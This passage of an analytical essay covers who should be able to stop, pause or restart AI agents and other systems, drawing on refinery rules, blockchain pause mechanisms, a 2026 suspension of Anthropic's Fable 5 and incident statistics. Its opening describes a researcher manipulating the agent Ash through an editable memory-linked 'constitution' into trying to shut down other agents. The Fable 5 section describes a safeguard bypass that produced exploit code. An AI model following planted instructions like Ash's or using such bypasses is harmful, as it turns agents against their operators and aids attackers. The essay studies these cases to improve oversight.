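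It also matters where the rule is kept, because a rule about who may stop or restart an agent gives little protection if a stranger can talk the agent into rewriting it. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, inside an open-source framework, and its owner's instructions were in files that Ash could edit. In a further test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to store a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and he added a "security test day" on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down, which Ash tried to do.

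## Designs that reserve the stop for a few

Anyone should be able to stop an agent only if stopping it does little harm, and some machines become more dangerous when stopped. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. That night the lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off the breakers in its cab, following the railway's instructions. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people, as Perez recounts.

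Turning off the burning engine released the train, though almost anyone would have done it. Somebody who understood the brakes might have set more of the hand brakes first. Accidents like this are the best argument for letting only a few people stop a system. But the firefighters were following the railway's instructions, so a list of authorized people would have helped only if those on it knew what the engine was doing.

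### Skill and sabotage

Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a certain order, which nobody can expect a visitor to know. Designers can build that order into an automatic shutdown sequence, so the person who starts it needn't know the steps. As these sequences improve, the case for reserving the stop for skilled people weakens.

Attackers could use even a perfectly safe stop for extortion. If an hour's outage of an AI service cost its customers a hypothetical $2 million, anyone able to halt the service at will could demand a large part of that sum to leave it running. An open stop would give this power to every account holder.

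A short list of authorized people doesn't help if someone attacks the stop system itself. In 2017, according to Perez, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker with that kind of access might force an unwanted stop or block a needed one.

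### Recommending and ordering a shutdown

In 2012 a corroded pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and caused a fire. California responded with a safety rule for petroleum refineries, which took effect in October 2017. The text from the California Department of Industrial Relations gives people on the site three powers:

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
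- Any employee may recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut down all or part of it because of a process safety hazard.
- The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown.

Anyone may refuse to work, but a refusal stops only that person's own task. A pipefitter who thinks a valve is about to fail can put down her tools, but the unit keeps running. To halt the unit, she has to convince the operator, who knows how to shut it down. The operator can act on his own authority and shouldn't need approval from the plant manager, which matters because the manager answers for production. The rule therefore keeps the pipefitter from halting the unit herself but leaves the operator fairly free to do so.

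The employer must document every recommendation to shut down and every shutdown, so an operator who ignores the pipefitter risks having investigators find her recommendation after a fire. But these provisions set no deadline for answering her. Written hazard reports must get a written reply within 30 days, and the employer must respond promptly to hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone. Employees may report hazards anonymously, which protects them from an angry supervisor, but an urgent report is harder to use when the operator can't ask its author for details, such as which pump is noisy.

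The Chevron fire shows that managers may not act on a good report. According to Cal/OSHA, California's workplace-safety agency, federal investigators found that Chevron's own process safety experts had recommended measures against the corrosion in five separate reports. The plant's managers had not carried them out, and the regulation then in force didn't require them to. The pipe failed exactly where the experts had predicted.

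Formal safety recommendations are now much harder to ignore. An employer may reject one only by showing in writing that it rests on material factual errors, is unrelated to process safety, or is infeasible, and cost alone doesn't make it infeasible. The pipefitter's recommendation lacks this protection, partly because an operator can't write a reasoned rejection while the pressure is rising. S.B. 966, a 2026 California bill, repeats the same three powers and would require employers to develop procedures for them by April 1, 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis.

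### A stop that costs money

MakerDAO, an organization that ran lending software on a blockchain, had no equivalent of the qualified operator. Its users put up digital assets as collateral to borrow Dai, a currency meant to stay worth one US dollar. Holders of a separate token, MKR, voted on changes to the system. Because one person could open many accounts, MakerDAO's shutdown rule counted MKR tokens rather than account holders.

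According to *Emergency Shutdown* by Sky (formerly MakerDAO), holders of MKR tokens who wanted a shutdown deposited them in a program called the Emergency Shutdown Module. Once the deposits reached a threshold, anyone could trigger the shutdown. A copy of an earlier MakerDAO manual, also titled *Emergency Shutdown*, adds that the module destroyed the deposited tokens immediately.

The shutdown could not be reversed. Users could claim their collateral from the old system, but they could borrow again only if somebody launched a new system with a new Dai. It is reasonable to make an irreversible stop harder to trigger than the stop on a conveyor.

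One purpose of the module was to protect the system against malicious voters, who might hold a majority, so it couldn't require a majority itself. The manual gives a threshold of 50,000 MKR. By May 2022 it was 100,000, and MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022) proposed raising it to 150,000, or about 15 percent of all the tokens. The increase was put to a vote and took effect.

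The case for a high threshold rests largely on a way to profit from an unwanted stop. Suppose an attacker borrows *b* tokens and sells them at price P. She then buys *k* tokens, the number the threshold requires, and destroys them to trigger the shutdown. If the shutdown cuts the price of MKR by a fraction *f*, she can buy back the tokens she owes for b·(1 − f)·P. Her profit is

b·P − b·(1 − f)·P − k·P = P·(b·f − k)

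Since f can't exceed 1, she loses money whenever the threshold is higher than the number of tokens she can borrow. Suppose she can borrow 80,000 and the shutdown makes them worthless. She gains the value of 30,000 tokens if the threshold is 50,000, but loses the value of 70,000 if it is 150,000. This calculation leaves out other ways to bet on a fall in price, so a cautious designer would set the threshold well above the borrowing limit.

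But honest holders lose their tokens too. Someone who discovers a critical bug can sell her MKR before the news spreads, or destroy it to stop the system for everybody's benefit, and selling pays her better. This is a volunteer's dilemma with a very high personal cost. Tripling the threshold also tripled the number of tokens honest holders would have to give up. A refund for justified stops would have removed this problem, but someone would have had to decide which stops were justified, and the malicious voters might have controlled that decision.

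When the threshold is high, token holders also need time to find enough others to meet it. MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM threshold and Increase the Governance Delay* (2021) asked holders about combining a higher threshold with a longer governance delay, the time between a vote and its taking effect. A longer delay gives a minority more time to block a malicious change, but it doesn't help against a thief who is already exploiting a bug.

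Sky now lists the module as deprecated. Requiring a similar deposit to halt an AI service would discourage pranksters, but it would also exclude a patient who sees an agent emailing her records to a stranger and can't afford it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a far more restricted stop on two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg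 Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates of their return.

| Date | What returned |
|---|---|
| June 26 | The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
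| June 30 | The government lifted the export controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned to users worldwide |

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence. The method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later emerged that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had used the method to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

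Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow, that nobody had shown it a harmful result, and that other public models could do the same things. When it repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, all of them succeeded, including some much weaker ones. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to every bypass, and wrote that a rule of recalling models over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

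Anthropic had a strong stake in these conclusions, and the government disclosed no specific finding that outsiders could compare with them. The government's case is easier to make from Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities behind safeguards, and somebody had got past one of them. Officials couldn't know within hours how wide the gap was, and attackers could have used a wide one during the investigation. Publishing the details might also have shown attackers how to get past the safeguard.

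The FAA reasoned similarly when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before it knew what had caused the crashes. But it acted after two crashes, and its published order stated a legal basis. The Commerce Department's directive is unpublished, and Perez could find no statement of its legal basis. If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal was an unwanted stop, though the officials who ordered it may have acted reasonably on what they knew.

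Using export controls also gave the stop an odd scope. They govern what foreigners may obtain, so the order restricted access by nationality, even though an American could have used the bypass just as well. If Anthropic had managed to follow the order exactly, it would have been too broad in one way and too narrow in another, and it might have barred some of the engineers best able to repair the safeguards.

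Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models remained available, so most users could switch to a weaker one. But National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that firms might have embedded the models in internal tools, customer systems and agents. Any firm that had done this first had to find out which of its programs relied on Fable 5. The stop was meant to protect computer systems, but it also kept people who were defending such systems from using Mythos 5 for two weeks or longer.

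The filter that Anthropic trained to restore access blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, so some of the disruption from the stop continued after the restart. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

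The government controlled the restart and let some organizations regain access before others. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Whoever runs a staged return can favour some firms over their competitors. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

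Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun to draft a common scale for bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would have scored very low on the first measure. The scale could help governments decide when to act, as long as someone other than the developer does the scoring.

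### Who can stop an AI system under the law

The Commerce Department used export controls partly because the United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. An executive order from early June recognized the risks of the most capable models, but Perez notes that it doesn't specify who may order a halt to a deployment.

Other federal safety laws are more specific about who can order a stop. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The EPA can issue its own order, for up to sixty days, when a lawsuit isn't practicable. The FAA can ground aircraft immediately. Congress has given these agencies different amounts of freedom to act before they have to justify the action, but it hasn't decided how much freedom an agency should have to stop an AI system.

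The main AI provisions, enacted and proposed, give the stop to various organizations and their staff.

| Provision | Who could stop the system | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | Postponed to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organization using a high-risk system, which must suspend it if it has reason to consider it a risk | Postponed to the same dates |
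| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission, which may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Scheduled to apply from August 2, 2026 |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The service's operator, at a government agency's request | Enacted |
| California's S.B. 1047 | The developer | Vetoed in September 2024 |

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. That month, members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), but Congress had not enacted it by October 4, 2026, the date of Perez's article.

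None of the provisions in the table lets people stop an AI system that acts on them. A job applicant who notices that a screening system rejects everyone from her town can complain, but she can't suspend it. S.B. 1047 would have made developers consider the disruption a shutdown could cause. That risk is a good reason to involve someone who knows what depends on the model, though the developer's customers may know more about that than the developer does.

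The EU's overseer has a difficult job. Perez cites research showing that people tend to trust a machine even when it is wrong, and that their attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them. One study he cites examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people could not perform the checks those policies relied on. The overseer may also take the blame for an accident despite having had little control. If only one trained person may stop the system, her training only partly prepares her for the job, and nobody else can press the button when her attention lapses.

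Perez's survey covered forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, including laws, international agreements and company policies. Most don't mention interruption, and only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a halt, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. Even a restricted stop needs those rules, since several firms may each control part of an agent, with no single firm able to halt all of it.

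Public stops can also do damage that outlasts them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Court review did little to protect the drillers, but it forced the department to defend its reasons in public, which the Commerce Department has not had to do for Fable 5.

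### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez's incident study shows who stops AI systems in practice. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the 1,400 incidents, and Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Its developer or operator withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency or executive ordered it | 58 |
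| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system acted in real time | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

Companies, agencies and courts made 209 of the 241 stops. Most of these systems had no open stop, so this doesn't show that a restricted stop works better than an open one. Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. After a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but he recorded the incident as unstopped.

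In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. Adding the 241 incidents in which people or machines did stop it gives 581 in which a stop was available, and it was used in only 41 percent of them. Evidently, companies and agencies with the authority to stop a system still leave it running in many dangerous incidents. The true rate of stopping could be much higher, though, because the database tends to miss early stops.

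In the other 632 incidents no stop was available, though Perez judged that one was possible. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in 126. This split depends heavily on how he coded deepfakes and other harmful content on platforms. He counted these cases as missing legal authority, even though no reliable way exists to screen out such content beforehand. Someone who gave more weight to the lack of reliable screening would classify many of them as technical.

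The result reverses for agentic systems, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Letting more people stop a system by law accomplishes nothing if the system has no working stop. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about an agent that sends emails or moves records.

The count of unstopped incidents is more reliable than the explanations for them. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Adjusted for chance, the second figure is 0.32, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez also re-examined 24 hard cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

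### Whether a report can replace a button

The main objection to a restricted stop is that the person who sees the danger may be unable to stop the system. Perez imagines an agent that controls an oven and lets it overheat while the only person at home is a child who has no account with the service and doesn't understand it. Supporters of restriction can reply that the child can report the danger, for instance by phoning a parent who has an account.

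Reports can work even when the people who write them cannot stop the system. Amazon researchers had no power to halt Fable 5, but their warning reached the government, which, rightly or wrongly, ordered its suspension three days after release. Chevron's experts were at least as well qualified, and their managers had far more time to act because corrosion is slow, yet the experts' five reports led to no action. Those managers would have had to pay for the repairs, while the Commerce Department lost no revenue when Fable 5 went offline. A report therefore has a better chance of being acted on when it reaches someone who doesn't profit from keeping the system running, although that person may also stop it too readily.

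How good must the response to reports be? Suppose that an open stop on a refinery unit leads to two unwanted shutdowns a year, at $5 million each, and that reserving the stop for the operator reduces this to one every five years. The restriction then saves $9 million a year. Suppose also that a real emergency occurs once every ten years, that missing it does $500 million of harm, and that in 90 percent of emergencies a witness would press the button if she could, or report the danger if she couldn't. If the operator responds properly and in time to a fraction *r* of those reports, the restriction costs

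0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − r) × $500 million = $45 million × (1 − r)

a year in extra missed stops. Restriction is worthwhile only if r is above 80 percent. If an unwanted shutdown cost $500,000 instead, r would have to be above 98 percent, which few operators could manage. The case for reserving the stop therefore depends mostly on how much an unwanted stop costs.

People may also report a danger more readily than shut down a refinery, because a report commits them to less. If witnesses reported 99 percent of emergencies but would press the button in only 90 percent, restricting the button would be worthwhile at the $5 million price when r is above about 73 percent. An easy, well-advertised way to report can partly make up for the lack of a button.

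Reserving the stop for a few people is inadequate when harm can occur before a message reaches them. At Clapham Common, passengers were breaking windows well before the station assistant got permission to open the doors, and the child with the oven may have only a few minutes. The people nearby need their own stop, even a limited one, such as a switch that cuts power only to the oven.

Slower dangers leave time to report a problem, but the report can't wait indefinitely for an answer. Toyota's line stops if nobody answers a worker's call for help, but a refinery can't safely do the same if an unattended shutdown could cause a fire. It could instead pass an unanswered recommendation to a second qualified operator after a few minutes, so that the pipefitter's warning doesn't depend on one busy person.

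## Making an unwanted stop cheaper

In the refinery example, the case for restricting who may press the stop button depended mostly on how much harm an unwanted shutdown would do, and designers can reduce that harm. Under the earlier break-even rule, reducing it also lets a witness press the button on weaker evidence.

Designers can stop only part of the system, let work in progress finish, give someone a few minutes to cancel the stop, make the stop expire, or bring the system back in stages. Each method also leaves some danger, because part of the system keeps running or restarts before anyone is sure it is safe.

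### Pausing part of a lending system

Compound is lending software that runs on a blockchain. People deposit digital currency to earn interest, and others borrow it against collateral. The software makes loans without human approval, so a thief who finds a bug can act long before token holders finish voting. In 2019 Compound's developers gave an account called the *pause guardian* the power to switch off some functions instantly.

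OpenZeppelin (2019), a security firm, audited the change. In the first draft, the guardian could both pause and unpause. In the revised version, only the administrator can unpause. When someone sends an instruction to change a pause setting, the permission check works like this:

1. If the sender is neither the guardian nor the administrator, the contract rejects the instruction.
2. If the instruction is to pause, the contract carries it out.
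3. If the instruction is to unpause, the contract carries it out only for the administrator.

A worker on the packaging line could ignore the site rule and restart the belt herself, but Compound's guardian can't do the equivalent because the code enforces its rule.

The developers intended the administrator's instructions to wait in a public queue for at least two days, so that users could leave before an unwelcome change. This also means that a mistaken pause lasts at least two days. Compound limited the damage by restricting what the guardian could pause. *Compound V2*, by cursedid0l, quotes the code that runs when somebody asks for a loan, which rejects the request if borrowing is paused in that market, before checking the collateral. Repaying a loan and withdrawing a deposit don't depend on a pause setting, so a mistaken pause kept new money out without trapping existing deposits.

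One of the pausable functions, *liquidation*, was dangerous to stop. It protects lenders when a borrower's collateral loses too much value, by letting others repay part of the loan and take collateral in exchange. OpenZeppelin warned that a dishonest guardian could make risky bets with borrowed money and pause liquidations if the bets went badly. Compound kept the guardian's power to pause liquidations, which might be needed against a thief who exploits them.

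Even honest experts can disagree about whether such a pause is safe. When the digital currency USDC fell below its usual value of one dollar, Gauntlet, a firm that advises lenders on risk, recommended pausing the markets of another lender, Aave. *USDC Pause pros and cons*, a post on Aave's forum, advised against pausing for the time being because lenders could lose money if other prices crashed while liquidations were off.

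### Compound's pause in November 2025

The current version, Compound III, has a broader pause. Compound's *Governance* describes one function with five switches, for deposits, transfers, withdrawals and two steps of liquidation. Either the guardian or the token holders can turn each switch on or off. The documentation mentions no separate restriction on unpausing, so Compound seems to have dropped the rule that only the administrator may restart.

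The guardian's power to block withdrawals was used in November 2025, when two related tokens, deUSD and sdeUSD, ran into trouble. According to The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets*, sdeUSD had fallen to $0.86 while the price feed still listed it at $1.06, so borrowers could use it as collateral at 23 percent above its market price. On Gauntlet's advice, Compound stopped withdrawals and new loans in the three markets that accepted the tokens. Users could still repay loans and add collateral.

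Two of the markets reopened after about a day, on November 6, once new risk limits had taken effect. Token holders had approved the limits, which Gauntlet proposed, by about 642,000 votes to 51,000. The third market stayed closed longer because it might have been short of reserves. The price of deUSD fell to about three cents on November 6, so the pause was not a mistake.

The pause still affected people who had nothing to do with deUSD. None of the five switches controls only new loans, so Compound couldn't stop them without also stopping withdrawals. Ledger, a separate company, offered access to Compound's markets through a partner, and Ledger's *Earn* (2025) shows that its customers couldn't withdraw their money either. The Defiant gives no figure for what the pause cost these users or how much it saved.

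A stop can also be too narrow and miss the danger. A designer can prepare for both problems by offering several scopes. *Emergency Pause* describes how administrators of Maple, another lending project, can pause a single contract, the whole system, or everything except one named function. The last option lets them keep a function they need for the repair running.

### Finishing or reversing work in progress

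An abrupt stop can leave work half done, which may be worse than either finishing it or never starting. In one OpenZeppelin design, a pause blocks new operations but leaves committed ones alone. Ordinary business software often gives running work a deadline to finish instead. Workato's *Stop an on-prem agent*, for example, describes a program (not an AI agent) that has 30 seconds by default to shut down without losing pending requests.

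Those 30 seconds are dangerous if the work is the problem. An AI agent that deletes 50 files a second would delete another 1,500 before the deadline. Reversing the work avoids this, and TechTarget, a trade publication, describes stops that return a database to its last safe state. But a reversal can't recall an email, and it can also undo good work that others have since relied on. A separate program should carry out the reversal, since an agent that deletes the wrong files may restore the wrong ones too.

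A designer can often reduce the harm from an unwanted stop by changing the order of the steps. For example, an agent that moves a file can copy it, check the copy and only then delete the original. If the agent is stopped halfway, somebody has to delete the extra copy, but if it had deleted the original first, there could be no file left.

### A few minutes to cancel

Toyota's andon cord, London's train alarms between stations and OpenAI's 30-minute rule all leave time to check an alarm before anything stops. The delay filters out mistaken alarms without discouraging anyone from raising the alarm, but the system keeps running in the meantime, and the person allowed to cancel the stop can be wrong.

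As before, let d be the chance that the danger is real, U the harm from an unwanted stop and M the harm from a missed one. The named person cancels a share q of unwanted stops in time. With probability w she wrongly cancels a needed stop, which leads to the full harm M. If she lets a needed stop go ahead, the system still does harm H during the delay. The delay reduces expected losses if

(1 − d)·q·U > d·(w·M + (1 − w)·H)

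Suppose an unwanted stop costs an online service $20,000, a missed one costs $1 million, and one alarm in ten is real. A real fault does $3,000 of harm a minute. If each stop is delayed by ten minutes, the person on duty cancels 80 percent of the false alarms and 1 percent of the real ones. On average, the delay saves $14,400 per alarm in unwanted stops and adds about $4,000 in harm, so it is well worth having.

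A longer delay can save less. If 30 minutes let her cancel 95 percent of the false alarms, the net saving would fall from about $10,400 to $7,200, because real faults would run for three times as long. Her judgment matters even more than the length of the delay, because the ten-minute delay does more harm than good if she wrongly cancels more than about 12 percent of the real alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff made this kind of mistake in June 2026, when they advised that the agents' run could continue.

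Designers can also carry out the less disruptive part of a stop immediately and delay only the rest. For example, a service could refuse new requests while the person on duty decides whether to interrupt those already in progress. This makes H smaller, and a false alarm does little harm if she cancels the stop quickly.

### Stops that expire

Someone has to remember to end a pause that has no time limit. Lido, which pools its users' digital currency to earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain, built GateSeals, which trigger pauses that end automatically. Changes at Lido need a vote of its token holders, which can take several days. According to Lido, GateSeals let a committee pause important functions such as withdrawals much sooner if three of its six members agree.

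Lido's *GateSeal* describes a pause that ends without a restart command. An ordinary contract records only whether it is paused, but Lido's contracts record when they will resume. The committee can use each GateSeal only once, for at most 14 days, and an unused GateSeal expires within a year. A dishonest committee can therefore do no more than block withdrawals for 14 days. Token holders can vote to end the pause sooner or extend it.

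*Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* proposed keeping the arrangement past its first expiry date in May 2024. It calls this downside limited because a false alarm stops only withdrawals, and only for a time. That seems reasonable, but it hasn't been tested by a real false alarm. *CircuitBreaker*, a 2026 proposal to replace GateSeals, says they went three years without being used.

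If the pause ends before anyone repairs the fault, the system restarts with the fault still in it. In the 2026 proposal's estimate, token holders might need at least 14 days to act: five for a vote, five for a second vote if too few people took part in the first, and at least four for a further waiting period. The longest GateSeal pause is also 14 days, which leaves no time to find the fault. CircuitBreaker therefore starts with a pause of 21 days, so a mistaken pause that nobody lifts could last a week longer than before.

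Using up the permission to stop creates a different risk. Four Pillars, a research firm, points out that if a committee pauses two of the eight contracts covered by a GateSeal, it can't use the same GateSeal to pause the other six later. Under Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, a committee instead gets one pause for each contract assigned to it, and still can't restart any of them. Under the initial settings, it must also send a test message at least once a year or lose the power to pause. The test gives some assurance that the members can still act, but if they forget it, nobody can use that stop until token holders appoint a committee again.

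Compound had such a gap when one of its guardian roles, separate from the pause guardian, expired on February 17, 2025. Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) proposed renewing it 37 days later, on March 26. Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) asked for a four-year extension to avoid interruptions. Frequent expiry keeps people from holding power out of habit, but only if someone tracks the expiry dates.

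Lido makes deposits much easier to stop than withdrawals. According to Lido, any single member of another committee can halt deposits after its monitoring program detects a malicious attempt to interfere. Requiring one member to halt deposits but three of six to halt withdrawals makes sense because halting deposits keeps new money out for a while, whereas halting withdrawals traps money that people may need.

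### Restarting in stages

A staged restart brings back a small or relatively safe part of the system first, so some work can resume before anyone is certain about the rest. Compound staged its return by market in November 2025. Lending software can also stage a return by function. Gauntlet describes a feature in some lending systems that gives borrowers a grace period after an outage before others may liquidate them. Without it, borrowers could lose collateral because they couldn't add more during the outage.

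Restarting in stages wastes time after a false alarm, since there is no repair to test. At Euler, another lending project, people with the power to unpause simply restore the system as it was if the alarm was false, while a genuine threat leads to a different procedure. Someone in a hurry might call a real fault a false alarm, so she should have to explain what caused the alarm. Failing to find a fault doesn't prove that there isn't one.

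### MuleSoft's switch for AI agents

In the summer of 2026 MuleSoft, a business-software company owned by Salesforce, announced a product for AI agents that combines several of these methods. MuleSoft says an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or everything in one customer's account. A soft stop lets work in progress finish, while a hard stop cuts off the agent's traffic at once. Stopping an agent also revokes its credentials, and a "Restore" command returns the agent to its earlier state.

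MuleSoft claims that recovering from a false positive takes "a few seconds, not a weekend of remediation". A few seconds may be enough to give the restart command, but someone first has to work out that the alarm was false. If that takes 20 minutes, customers wait that long. Circumstances can also change while the agent is off, so an appointment it was about to book may have gone to somebody else.

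MuleSoft's technical documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a narrower feature than the announcement. It covers only stopping whole agents, and only on systems that customers run themselves. Monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, then a person reviews the agent's history and decides whether to block the agent. To bring it back, a person confirms that it is safe and selects "Restore Model Access". The documentation lists one set of permissions for the whole process and describes no second approval. This simple process makes a false alarm easy to correct, but the person who restores the agent may be the one who most wants it back.

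### A hospital group with 500 scheduling agents

A hypothetical hospital group uses 500 AI agents, one per clinic, to handle appointments. Each agent handles four requests an hour, so together they handle 2,000 an hour, or 20,000 in a ten-hour day. One request in ten is a cancellation. If the agents stop, thirty clerks who normally do other work can together handle 300 requests an hour.

Each request that a clerk handles costs the group $10, and each one that has to wait costs $20. If nobody stops a fault in time, it does $5,000 of harm at each clinic it affects, or $2.5 million across all 500. The group could use these rules:

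| | One conversation | One clinic's agent | Cancellations by all agents | All 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may stop it** | The patient or any employee | Any employee, until 50 agents are off | Any employee | The duty manager or the on-call engineer, acting alone |
| **Work in progress** | The agent makes no more changes | The agent has 30 seconds to finish a booking | Unfinished cancellations lapse | Agents have 30 seconds to finish bookings, then lose access |
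| **Fallback** | A clerk phones the patient | Clerks take the clinic's requests | Agents keep booking, and clerks handle cancellations | Clerks take urgent requests first, and the rest wait |
| **Who may restart it** | The patient or a clerk | The clinic's supervisor | The duty manager | The duty manager and a senior clinician together |
| **Evidence** | The patient confirms what she wants | The last 20 changes match what patients asked for | Staff have fixed the cause, and 200 trial cancellations are correct | The cause of a false alarm, or a tested repair |
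| **Time allowed** | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 30 minutes for a false alarm, 4 hours to begin a staged restart |

If the time runs out, the stop stays in place and the decision passes to someone more senior. This uses GateSeal's deadline but not its automatic restart. The exception is a single conversation, where the patient can start a new one after 15 minutes.

The agents also always book a patient's new slot before giving up the old one, so a sudden halt while moving an appointment can leave the patient with two appointments but never without one.

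An open stop works well for a single conversation. If 1 percent of patients used it needlessly, the clerks would get 200 extra calls a day, which is about 7 percent of what they can handle and would cost $2,000. If patients could also stop all 500 agents, and only one conversation in 100,000 led to a needless stop of that kind, there would still be one every five days. If each lasted four hours, 8,000 requests would arrive, of which the clerks would handle 1,200 and the other 6,800 would wait. Each stop would cost $148,000, or nearly $30,000 a day on average, even though patients would misuse it a thousand times less often than the single-conversation stop.

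A patient also can't easily judge whether all 500 agents are faulty, because she can see that an agent has misunderstood her but not what is happening at other clinics. Her stop should therefore cover only her own conversation. The group can still learn from many such stops, for instance by paging the duty manager when ten patients stop their conversations within ten minutes. With 200 needless stops a day, spread evenly and independently, chance alone would trigger this page about every day and a half.

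Any employee may stop a single agent, because the clerks can easily take over its four requests an hour. A one-hour stop costs $40, so by the break-even rule it is worthwhile when the chance of a fault at that clinic is above 0.8 percent. But one malicious or badly mistaken employee could stop agent after agent. The clerks can cover for 75 agents before anyone has to wait, so the group sets a limit of 50 and pages the duty manager when employees reach it. Each further stop needs her agreement.

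Every employee can also be allowed to stop cancellations, even though that stop covers all 500 clinics. It leaves the clerks with about 200 requests an hour, which they can manage, and patients can still book. A stop on new bookings would cover the same clinics but do far more harm, because patients would have to wait for care. Compound's 2019 design made a similar distinction by pausing new loans but not repayments.

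Suppose an overnight update makes the agents treat every patient who hasn't confirmed an appointment as wanting to cancel it. At 9:10 a receptionist at the eye clinic finds that three people in her waiting room have lost their appointments, and stops her clinic's agent. She calls the heart clinic, where the same thing has happened, and at 9:20 she stops cancellations everywhere. She doesn't need to persuade anyone or understand the update.

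The stop doesn't bring back the lost appointments. To make them easier to restore, the group keeps each freed slot empty for 30 minutes. Clerks can return the slots that agents freed after 8:50, but they have to phone patients who lost their slots earlier. The drawback of holding slots empty is that other patients might have used them.

Before the duty manager allows cancellations again, the agents draft 200 without carrying any out, and clerks compare the drafts with what patients wanted. If all 200 are correct, the true error rate is probably below 1.5 percent. At 200 cancellations an hour, that could still mean three wrong ones, so the group keeps holding freed slots after the restart.

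Stopping all 500 agents would leave most of the work undone, because the clerks can handle only 15 percent of it. The group therefore lets only two people on duty do this, and either can act alone. Any employee can ask them to. If neither answers within five minutes, the software stops cancellations everywhere and pages the next manager. Stopping only cancellations does much less harm than a full stop if the request was mistaken, but it won't help if the agents are, say, sending patients' records to strangers. For that, the group needs a way to stop only outgoing messages with records attached, which would also do little harm if used by mistake.

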